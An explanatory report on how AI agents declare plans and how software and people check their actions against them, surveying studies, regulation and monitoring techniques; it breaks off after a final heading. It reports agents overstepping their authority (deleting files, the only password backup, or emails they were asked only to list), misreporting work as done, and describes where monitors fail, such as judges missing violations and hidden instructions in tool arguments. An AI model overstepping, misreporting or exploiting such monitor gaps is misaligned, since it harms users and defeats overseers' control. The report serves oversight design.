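Even if surprises are fairly rare, a long plan will probably have to change. If a job has 40 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning up something that changes the plan, the chance that the plan stays the same throughout is 0.95^40, or about 13%. For a ten-step job, it is about 60%. The 5% is invented, but even at 2% the 40-step plan would change more often than not.

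The agent can therefore declare its work in stages while the envelope stays fixed. On Friday the manager approves the envelope, the six-step outline, and a detailed plan for copying the records. On Saturday morning the agent adds a detailed plan for comparing and repairing the records, which can now deal with the addresses. On Sunday morning it adds one for the switchover.

With staging, the agent can include what it learns on Friday night in Saturday's plan, instead of treating it as an exception to a plan that somebody approved before the facts were known. The manager also reads the details of the switchover on the day it happens, when they are much more likely to be right. Staging doesn't reduce the number of surprises, which would still average two over the 40 steps.

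If every stage needed the manager's approval, an agent that was ready for its next stage at three in the morning would lose hours waiting. Software could accept Saturday's plan automatically, as long as the plan stays within the envelope and contains nothing irreversible. The manager should see the plan for the switchover even if it meets those conditions.

### Which amendments need approval?

Surprises within a stage call for amendments. Zhu and Wang propose a rule for deciding which ones can pass without a person. The person in charge first approves a root contract, which sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources and the condition for success. The agent may then change its plan, but it has to supply evidence that the new version is no broader than the contract. There are four possible results:

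- The software allows the amendment if the evidence holds.
- It denies the amendment if it finds a way in which the new plan would break the contract.
- If it can't tell, it blocks the agent's protected actions, meaning those that affect the outside world.
- If the rules or the relevant facts have changed since the last authorisation, it suspends the work until somebody or something authorises the plan afresh.

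A change to the root contract requires a new contract, not an amendment. The person in charge has to approve it, and the work starts again under it.

Their main example is an agent that has to find out why a software release failed. It may select an unreviewed version, and it may send customers' traffic to that version, but it may not do both unless somebody has recorded a review in between. Partway through, the agent replaces its goal with an easier one, getting the site to respond, and drops the review from its plan. Every remaining action is on the permitted list, but the software that checks the plan rejects the amendment before the agent has sent any traffic, because the new plan could reach a forbidden outcome.

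Zhu and Wang tested the mechanism on 96 cases, half with a plan that had drifted from the task and half with a harmless change. It prevented every forbidden outcome and let all 48 harmless cases finish. This is good evidence that the rule is coherent, but weaker evidence about real work, because the cases come from a small formal world in which the designers had listed every action and its effects. The mechanism doesn't interpret ordinary language, so somebody would first have to translate "compare every record" into its terms.

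For the database agent, the rule might sort amendments like this:

| Amendment | Who accepts it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in smaller batches after a timeout | Software | Same result, same limits |
| Add another comparison | Software | A stricter test |
| Raise the expected cost from $900 to $1,400 | Software, with a note to the manager | Still under the limit |
| Move the lock from 16:00 to 15:00 | Manager | Staff have told customers to expect it at 16:00 |
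| Compare a sample of records instead of all of them | Manager | An easier test of success |
| Change the fallback | Manager | Others rely on it when the agent is in trouble |
| Send faulty addresses to an outside cleaning service | Manager, as a new declaration | The envelope forbids it |
| Raise the spending limit | Manager, as a new declaration | It changes the envelope |

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly gives a contract a new version number only when the required behaviour changes, not when the agent achieves the same behaviour by different means. Cases like the 15:00 lock are harder, because the amendment breaks no limit but disrupts other people's plans. Software can recognise these cases only if the declaration marks which times and steps other people depend on.

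The agent has to record an amendment to its plan before it takes the changed action. Otherwise it could open the payroll database, add payroll to the plan a second later, and show no deviation. The log of amendments needs the same protection from tampering as the action record.

Software should compare each amendment with the original envelope, not only with the previous version. If it automatically accepted any increase of up to 10% over the previous spending limit, ten amendments could raise a $2,000 limit to more than $5,000 without anyone's approval. Zhu and Wang avoid this by checking every change against all the levels above it, up to the root contract.

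### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding agents can already write a plan and wait for approval. *Permission modes*, from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and proposes changes. In most sessions, the agent can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can also ask for more planning or edit the plan in a text editor.

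But approval ends plan mode. The plan has helped the user and the agent agree on an approach, but what the agent may then do without asking depends on the permission setting the user picked when approving, not on the plan's content. The user can choose, for example, to review every edit by hand or to use auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile text. Anthropic warns that auto mode reduces prompts without guaranteeing safety. The second model compares actions with the request rather than the plan, so if the plan listed three files and the agent edited a fourth for good reason, the edit would deviate from the plan but fit the request.

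Plan modes are also optional. xAI's *Plan Mode* sensibly recommends planning for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renaming. Its agent can also enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that can run commands on a company's databases, including commands that change the databases' structure. In plan mode it can only read. But by default it starts work as soon as it receives a task, so someone who gave it the weekend migration would have to remember to ask for a plan first.

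### Signed limits on payments

Payments are further along than coding in that other parties check the agent's action against limits set in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an AI agent can buy things for a user. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign it. Otherwise, they sign limits beforehand in a document called an open mandate.

Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for at most $200 by Friday evening. The purchase would then go as follows:

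1. The agent drafts the limits, and a screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who signs. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use it, and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. The agent finds tickets, and the seller signs a description of exactly what is in the basket.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that basket. It contains a hash, a short code calculated from the basket's contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
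4. The seller checks the hash and every limit. The company that holds the user's card details separately checks the payment limits before it releases them.

If the tickets cost $210, the purchase fails at the last step, however good the agent's reasons for going over. The checks run in ordinary code instead of a language model, and the specification tells the other parties to regard the agent as a potential attacker. The signed documents can later serve as evidence in a dispute about what the user agreed to. (Google launched the protocol with different names for these documents, Intent and Cart Mandates, which appear in Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*.)

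This is closer to a clearance than anything in the coding agents, but it has weak points. The agent drafts the limits, so a mistaken or manipulated agent could write "at most $2,000" and the user might sign without reading. To stop the agent from buying tickets twice, the specification also forbids it to present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. But the agent is the potential attacker and could ignore this rule, so in practice the sellers and card companies would have to catch a second purchase themselves.

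The scheme works largely because a purchase can be described by a few fields, such as an item, a price and a date. A payroll run can be specified in a similar way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks each of the agent's actions against the authorisation. This format would suit the database agent's spending limit and deadline, but not the requirement that it repair the addresses sensibly.

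### Do any rules demand a plan in advance?

The EU AI Act doesn't specify what an agent should declare in its articles on record-keeping and human oversight, which are the ones closest to the subject. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category under the Act, so its general rules for AI systems and models apply to them. The two articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. An agent that moves a customer database would probably not count as high-risk. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the articles until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

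The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. This provides something like an action record, but no statement of intent to compare it with.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's rule on human oversight, requires that the people in charge can monitor the system, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. A declared plan isn't mandatory, but it could help a company comply, because unexpected performance is easier to detect if somebody has written down what to expect. The database agent's fallback changes at step 6 because stopping in a safe state depends on how far the switchover has got. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, so more specific rules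 may follow.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published its expectations for AI agents in financial services in November 2026. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation, but authorisation is permission for a firm to offer a service, not approval of what an agent plans to do on a given day.

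Security agencies have concentrated on individual actions. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval of any action where an error would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A company could follow that advice without seeing a plan, although the approver would know when to expect a request if the agent listed its irreversible actions in advance.

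Singapore's framework comes closest to asking for a declared plan. IMDA recommends that companies log an agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can verify them, and that the agent summarise its understanding of the task before it proceeds. For complex work, it suggests that a person edit the plan before approving it, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside the scope of its work. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

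## Do AI agents carry out the plans they declare?

AI agents often don't carry out the plans they declare, at least among the models researchers have tested. An agent that has its plan only as text tends to skip steps or take them out of order, especially when the plan is long. Software that gives the agent one step at a time can keep the steps in order. Researchers know less about the extra actions that agents add to their plans, and these may matter most for safety.

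### A plan in the prompt

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of 134 chores in a simulated home, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, 1,341 and 204 of them respectively. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix. Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions:

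1. **No plan.** The agent reads the task, takes one action, looks at the result and chooses the next action.
2. **A plan as text.** The model first writes a plan, which then sits in the prompt while the same step-by-step loop runs. Nothing forces the agent to follow it.
3. **An enforced plan.** The model names one of four planning styles, and software passes the task to a program built for that style. The program controls what happens next.

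The four styles are a fixed list of steps, a list the agent revises as it goes, a set of subgoals carried out by separate workers, and a search. In a search, the agent tries several candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and a language model judge picks the best attempt.

The second condition resembles the plan modes in coding agents, where an approved plan guides the agent without binding it. To measure how often agents kept to such plans, Oota and colleagues wrote a verifier that uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It discards declared steps that don't describe an action and looks for the rest in the record of the agent's actions. A run passes only if the verifier finds all the remaining steps in the declared order, though other actions may come between them.

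One agent, for example, declared that it would go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to one countertop and then another before taking a mug, and did the rest as declared. By the verifier's rules, this agent kept to its plan. Most didn't:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
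| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The range of 22% to 45% in the paper's abstract for the first three sets of tasks leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs. The paper attributes the better results on WebArena to shorter plans. But its table shows that plans there average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about the same as for the other sets of tasks, so the reason for the better results is unclear.

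These percentages are rough, because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, which involve household chores, and agreed on only 71. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the verifier. The verifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but neither is very reliable. A manager and an engineer would probably also disagree about whether an agent had followed its plan at some steps of a database migration.

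The verifier is also too strict with agents that choose the revisable style. These agents have declared that they may change the later steps, but the verifier still checks for the original ones, so some of the failures must be sensible revisions.

### Why long plans fare worse

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept to 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, 8.6% of those with eight to ten, and 4.2% of those with more than ten.

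This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent became less likely to follow its plan as the task went on. The verifier fails a run for a single missing step, and a longer plan has more steps to miss. If each step had the same 77% chance of being carried out, plans in the first three groups would be completed in full about 31%, 18% and 10% of the time, which is close to the observed rates. The fall was steeper on ALFWorld, where Gemma's rate dropped from 49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8% for six or seven, perhaps partly because every run had to end after 24 actions.

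An agent that carries out each step 77% of the time would carry out a 40-step plan in full about once in 35,000 attempts. It would need a success rate of 99.7% per step to carry out the full plan nine times out of ten. Unless agents became far more consistent, a monitor that treated any missing step as a deviation would therefore raise an alert on almost every long job. This is another reason to declare work in short stages and to judge each step separately instead of passing or failing the whole plan.

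The models were especially unlikely to keep to plans with subgoals. On ALFWorld, the three models kept to between 0.8% and 11.4% of these plans, compared with 30.5% to 49.4% of revisable lists. The plans with subgoals were also about twice as long, so the nesting itself may not be the cause.

### When software enforces the plan

Enforcing the plan helped the agents finish their tasks. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

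| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, style chosen by the model | Enforced, best single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, come from comparing a plan in the prompt with whichever style turned out best. That style wasn't known in advance, and across all the tasks Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models match the style to the task. The third column is therefore a fairer estimate of what enforcement would achieve today.

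The 0.92 also comes from the search style, which makes up to four attempts. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because three unplanned runs with the same judge reached 0.53. But an agent moving a live customer database can't start again from a fresh copy of the company. DeepSeek-V4's 0.84 on ALFWorld is more relevant to a job like that, because it used subgoals, which don't involve trying rival plans.

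Enforcement keeps the steps in order, but it can't ensure that the agent completes them. Oota and colleagues didn't run their verifier on the enforced plans, because the software dispatches the steps in order by design. Instead, they measured how much of each plan the agent finished within its action limit. With a fixed list of steps, DeepSeek-V4 finished the whole plan on 59% of the ALFWorld tasks but only 1% of the software bugs. Someone still has to check that each step had its intended result.

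### When somebody else writes the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agent got its plan from its instructions rather than writing one itself. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers also tried seven variations: no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with something extra, one in a different order, and one that repeated the standard plan every five steps.

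They scored each run in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that the agent performed at all. It falls when the agent omits something.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed. It falls when the agent adds a new kind of activity.

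The overall score is the cube root of coverage, order and fidelity multiplied together. Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and submits the result without testing it. Its coverage is 2/4, its order 2/4 and its fidelity 4/4, so its overall score is 0.63.

With a reminder every five steps, the runs that fixed their bugs had these average scores:

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
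|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Devstral-small did nearly everything in the plan but also took steps that weren't in it, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no steps but skipped some of the plan's phases. Devstral-small would rank first on a single score, but an overseer worried about unexpected actions might prefer DeepSeek-V3.

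Compared with the standard plan alone, adding reminders of the plan improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and barely changed that of the other three models. All four models fixed more bugs with reminders. Reminders take little effort to add, and they probably help because error messages and file contents accumulate as the agent works and draw its attention away from the original plan.

A high compliance score doesn't always mean that the agent was obeying the plan. Devstral-small mostly followed the standard plan even when its instructions contained no plan, presumably because it had learned to work that way in training. When the plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, the agent usually still reproduced it first. Testing whether an agent follows plans therefore requires plans that go against its habits.

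Liu and colleagues also found that agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, and fixed fewer of them. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell most, but in 349 cases it produced badly formed tool calls, which is a failure to use the software correctly more than a response to bad advice. The other models' results still suggest a risk for anyone who approves plans: a manager who deletes a step to make the plan tidier may stop the agent from doing something useful that it would have done unprompted.

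Some departures from the plan were improvements. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the bug was easy, and kept closer to the plan when the bug was hard. Without a plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, though repeated runs cut this to between 4 and 16. In cases that the researchers inspected, the agent following the plan had written a faulty test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have remembered the patch from training, so this is only weak evidence for letting agents skip tests.

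Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle a weekend's work. Liu and colleagues used models from 2025, and Oota and colleagues stopped every run after 24 actions. Stronger models may well follow plans more closely, but harder work could offset some of that gain. Compliance fell by 13% on average when Liu and colleagues moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, although that comparison covers only 31 of them.

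### Omitted, reordered and added actions

Suppose the database agent copies the records, compares the copies, locks the old database, and completes the switchover as declared. Between the second and third steps, it also sends the customer table to an outside server. The verifier that Oota and colleagues built would pass this run because it ignores anything the agent does between the declared steps. It would fail a run in which the agent's only mistake was leaving out one comparison.

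The fidelity score drops for unplanned work only if that work is a kind of activity missing from the plan. Any edit to the application's code counts as patching, so an agent that fixed the bug and also rewrote the login page would not lose points for the second edit. The score also counts each new kind of activity only once. With four planned phases, it drops to 4/5 whether the agent does one unplanned test run or a hundred.

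These choices are reasonable for studying how agents solve problems, where a second look at a file doesn't matter, but they are poor for oversight. Skipping a step or doing one out of order can cause harm. An omitted comparison can leave faulty records in the new database, and an early lock can stop the website from saving changes all weekend. But these deviations involve only work that the manager approved or expected. An added action can affect any system for which the agent has credentials, including ones nobody considered when approving the plan.

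So whether an agent keeps to 25% of its plans or all of them doesn't establish whether it is safe. To assess safety, researchers would have to compare each action with the operating envelope as well as check the record for each declared step.

### Why did the agent depart from its plan?

Some departures are *harmless improvisation*, such as looking on a second countertop, and a good monitor ignores them.

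Another cause is forgetting. A long job produces more text than a model can take in, so the harness periodically replaces older history with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while its full text was in their input, but they broke it in 30% of runs after a summary. For five models, Chen also checked whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents never broke rules that had been kept, but broke 38% of those that had been dropped. Putting the rule back after every summary reduced violations to zero and added only about 47 tokens (a few dozen words).

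Chen tested rules rather than declared plans, and deliberately kept the summaries short. But by Saturday, a plan from Friday evening is the kind of old text that a summary might drop. The harness should store the plan outside the conversation and put it back after each summary. Better models probably won't solve this. In work on robots, *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that a stronger model didn't remove the risk of relying on a safety rule stated only at the start of a long conversation.

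An agent may also change its plan for a good reason (*justified replanning*). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, reports that plans a model writes before it has seen the environment routinely break constraints or include impossible steps. One of the ALFWorld agents had to find a tomato, heat it and throw it away. It had one plan in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, which was more sensible than continuing to search the fridge.

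The action record alone often can't show why an agent skipped a planned step. If the database agent never compares the copies, it may have forgotten, or it may have found that the new system already does the comparison. An amendment recorded beforehand would show that the agent meant to change the plan and give a reason that somebody could check, though it wouldn't prove that the reason was honest.

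The most serious departure from a declared plan is *unauthorised action*, in which the agent does something its user hasn't allowed. It may do so to finish the job rather than to cause harm.

### Going beyond the request

For newer models, the best evidence on unauthorised action comes from tests of whether agents stay within a user's request. These requests aren't declared plans, but the tests do count actions the agent adds beyond what the user asked for.

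Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their authority. In a typical situation, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some instead of only listing them. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, each in one particular setup. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1%, compared with 19.3%).

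The tasks put agents in situations where other agents had already gone wrong, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in daily use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested agents on work closer to ordinary use. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had another model play the user from that point on. The agents ran on Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent got the lowest possible score for overreach in about seven out of ten runs.

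The rest included some clear failures. When the user only asked questions, GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 runs out of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one run, the user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change. The counts include edits to comments and notes, which many users wouldn't mind, but a monitor should still flag these edits if the agent had declared that it would only read files.

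Clear limits seem to reduce such additions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with and without a statement of what they were allowed to touch. Claude Code went out of scope in 17.1% of the paired runs without the statement and in none of those with it. In one clean-up task, it deleted the junk files the user wanted gone, but also the only backup of the company's production passwords. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success. Lim and Neo likewise found that GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never changed protected files when a written rule forbade it, although Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs out of 100.

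This is the most encouraging evidence for declaring an operating envelope. An agent that reads its limits before each stage may stay within them more often, even if no software checks its actions against them. Kimi K3 is an example of why that check is still necessary.

The harness, meaning the product built around the model, also makes a large difference. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different harnesses and measured out-of-scope rates from 1.1% to 27.7%. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which by default asks before continuing. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were obvious.

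Users' complaints suggest that agents more often ask too little than too much. Of the user-reported failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% involved an agent going beyond the scope of its task, 4.2% involved a consequential action without permission, and only 1.2% involved needless questions. However, people may be less likely to report a minor annoyance than a deleted file.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and picked out the episodes in which a developer visibly objected. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 10% it had overreached on its own initiative. One developer wanted to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent turned this small change into a full migration. Most episodes wasted time and reduced trust rather than doing irreversible damage.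 These figures exclude problems that no developer noticed.

In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early, so an overseer shouldn't rely on the agent's list of completed steps.

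## How can software check an agent's actions against its plan?

Software can block any tool call outside a declared set, test whether calls come in a permitted order, measure how far the finished record of the agent's actions differs from the plan, or ask a second language model whether the record matches the plan. The stricter methods rarely miss what they are designed to detect, but someone has to specify exactly what that is. Looser methods miss more, though they can work with a plan written in ordinary prose.

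| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared set | Permitted tools and arguments, and the next call | Look the call up | Allow or block | Blocks a useful call that nobody listed, or allows a listed call at the wrong time |
| Order rules | Rules about order, and the plan or the calls so far | Follow each rule through the sequence | Pass, or the step that breaks a rule | Flags a harmless reordering, or misses a danger that has no rule |
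| Alignment | The plan's steps and the finished record | Find the closest match between them | Skipped and added steps, and a score | Gives a trivial addition and a disastrous one the same score |
| Model judge | The plan and the record as text | Ask a language model whether they match | A verdict with reasons | Overlooks a violation, or explains it away |

### Blocking calls outside a declared set

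The simplest monitor keeps a list of what the agent may use, taken from its declaration. If the database agent tries to open the payroll database, which isn't on the list, the monitor blocks the call, whatever the agent's reasons.

A list of permitted tool names is too coarse to check an agent's actions against. If one tool runs any database command, copying a record and deleting a table are both calls to that tool, so the list must also cover arguments. Even then, a permitted command may start a script that does something else. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces policy in the operating system, beneath the agent's harness, where software can monitor both the command and what the script does to files.

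The list can also shrink during a job. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a *fence*, which withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted material. An agent that summarises emails could lose the ability to fetch web pages when it opens the first email. The fence blocks the plan if later steps need those tools, and otherwise doesn't affect it.

### Checking the order

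Like an access rule, a declared set can't catch a lock that comes too early. For that, the monitor needs a rule about order.

Take the rule "no deletion before a verified backup". It can be written in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, use this notation to check whether pilots and controllers follow procedure. Their pattern for forbidding an action before its authorisation gives:

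¬delete W verified

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The agent must not delete anything until it has performed a verification, and if it never performs one, it must never delete anything. The ordinary "until" would require a verification eventually, so an agent that neither verified nor deleted anything would break the rule.

To check that an agent verifies a backup before deleting anything, software can use a state machine with two states. It starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" when a verification succeeds. Any deletion in the "unverified" state is a violation. The sequence *back up, verify, delete* passes, and *back up, delete, verify* fails at the second step.

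The rule still has a hole. One verification on Friday would permit deletions all weekend, although customers keep changing their records. A second rule closes it:

G(change → (¬delete W verified))

G means "at every point", so each change to the data forbids deletion until there is a new verification.

Someone also has to define "verified" in the backup rule. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set conditions that earlier calls must meet. For example, a customer service agent may look up an order only if it has already looked up the customer, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. The backup rule would similarly require that the verification succeeded and covered the data the agent is about to delete.

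The Agent-C system checks each tool call before it runs and makes the model generate another if the call breaks a rule. In customer service tests, it raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the software refuses every forbidden call. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose much less, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Strict checking didn't reduce the amount of useful work, but most of the runs it corrected still didn't complete the task.

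Software can also check the whole plan before the agent starts, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does. If a path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the model, which repairs the plan. The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling a security alert, such as one that isolated a computer without approval, and the checker caught all seven. But it could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 policies from an existing system, because the rest depend on facts known only once the agent runs, such as who can read a shared file.

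Rules about the order of steps can easily be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 cases where an agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's own checker had passed. This is another reason to write the steps as a graph.

Software can also control the order of steps itself. In *COVENANT* (2026), a controller follows the workflow, gives the agent one step at a time and checks the result. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) instead learns a small state machine from records of past runs. The resulting monitor is fast, but it is based on what agents usually do rather than on what someone approved. If agents usually skipped the comparison of the two databases, the monitor would classify skipping it as normal.

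Checking events against rules is probably easier than identifying the events in raw data. The rules that Luvini and colleagues wrote gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial situations. The complete system, which also had to turn radio speech and surveillance data into events, scored 0.85 on real traffic, on a scale that combines missed violations with false alarms and where 1 is perfect. An agent's monitor similarly has to identify which of several hundred database queries belong to the step "compare the copies".

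### Aligning the record with the plan

An order rule gives only a pass or a fail. To find every difference between a plan and a record, software can use conformance checking, a method from process mining (the analysis of business process logs). *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the inputs as an event log and a model of the intended process, and the output as the places where they differ. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignment the state-of-the-art technique for this.

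Suppose the database agent declares four steps: A (copy), B (compare), C (lock) and D (switch). The record contains A, C, X and D. Software lines them up like this:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A | B | C | – | D |
| Record | A | – | C | X | D |
| Result | match | skipped | match | added | match |

*A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) defines the best alignment as the one with the fewest skipped and added steps. No alignment here can have fewer than two, because B isn't in the record and X isn't in the plan, so the cost is 2. In the worst alignment nothing matches, which makes four skipped steps and four added ones, at a cost of 8. A common score, called fitness, compares the two:

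fitness = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75

The score is 0.75 whether X reads a harmless file or deletes the backups. An agent that did all four steps but locked the database before comparing the copies would also score 0.75, because moving a step counts as skipping it in one place and adding it in another.

Steps therefore need weights. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an ordinary step, 0.1 for reading a harmless file and 100 for deleting the backups. If X reads the file, the total penalty is 1.1 out of a possible 7.1, and the fitness is 0.85. If X deletes the backups, the total penalty is 101 out of a possible 107, and the fitness is 0.06.

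When a plan is long, fitness can stay high even if the agent takes a heavily weighted step outside it. If an agent carries out 1,000 planned steps and also deletes the backups, the deletion counts for 100 out of 2,100, so fitness is still 0.95. The residual for aircraft has the same weakness, because it is an average. A monitor should therefore base alerts on the most serious single step and use fitness only to compare whole runs. Actions that nobody has classified should get a high weight by default, because people are least likely to have considered the consequences of an unexpected action.

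### Asking another model to judge

A language model can check an agent's actions against a plan that is too vague for the other methods. If the plan includes "check the copy" and the agent looked at ten records out of a million, an alignment may count the step as done, while a language model could judge that ten records are too few.

Language models used as judges miss violations that simple rules catch. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the judge received the whole conversation, every tool call and the source code of the rule-based grader. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader found by matching the parameters of calls, and it sometimes excused the agent's actions. When it also received the full audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, and a stronger model than the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, might do better.

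Checking an agent's actions against its plan is hard partly because the logs can be long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that models and people agreed strongly on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a certain file. The models struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined effect. This would be harder still for an agent that worked all weekend, because its log would be longer.

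*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that people should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their figures for agent quality. A judge that catches 15 of 27 violations and reports ten in a month has probably missed another eight.

*Claw-Eval* sensibly uses fixed rules wherever a rule can settle the question, and a model for the rest. This division also helps because an attacker may have written some of the text the model reads. *PlanGuard* (2026) has one model write a reference plan without seeing outside material, and another check the agent's actions against that plan. An attacker could try to deceive the second model by hiding instructions in the arguments of a tool call. Strict formats for dates and amounts would stop many such attempts, but the body of an email has no strict format.

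### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

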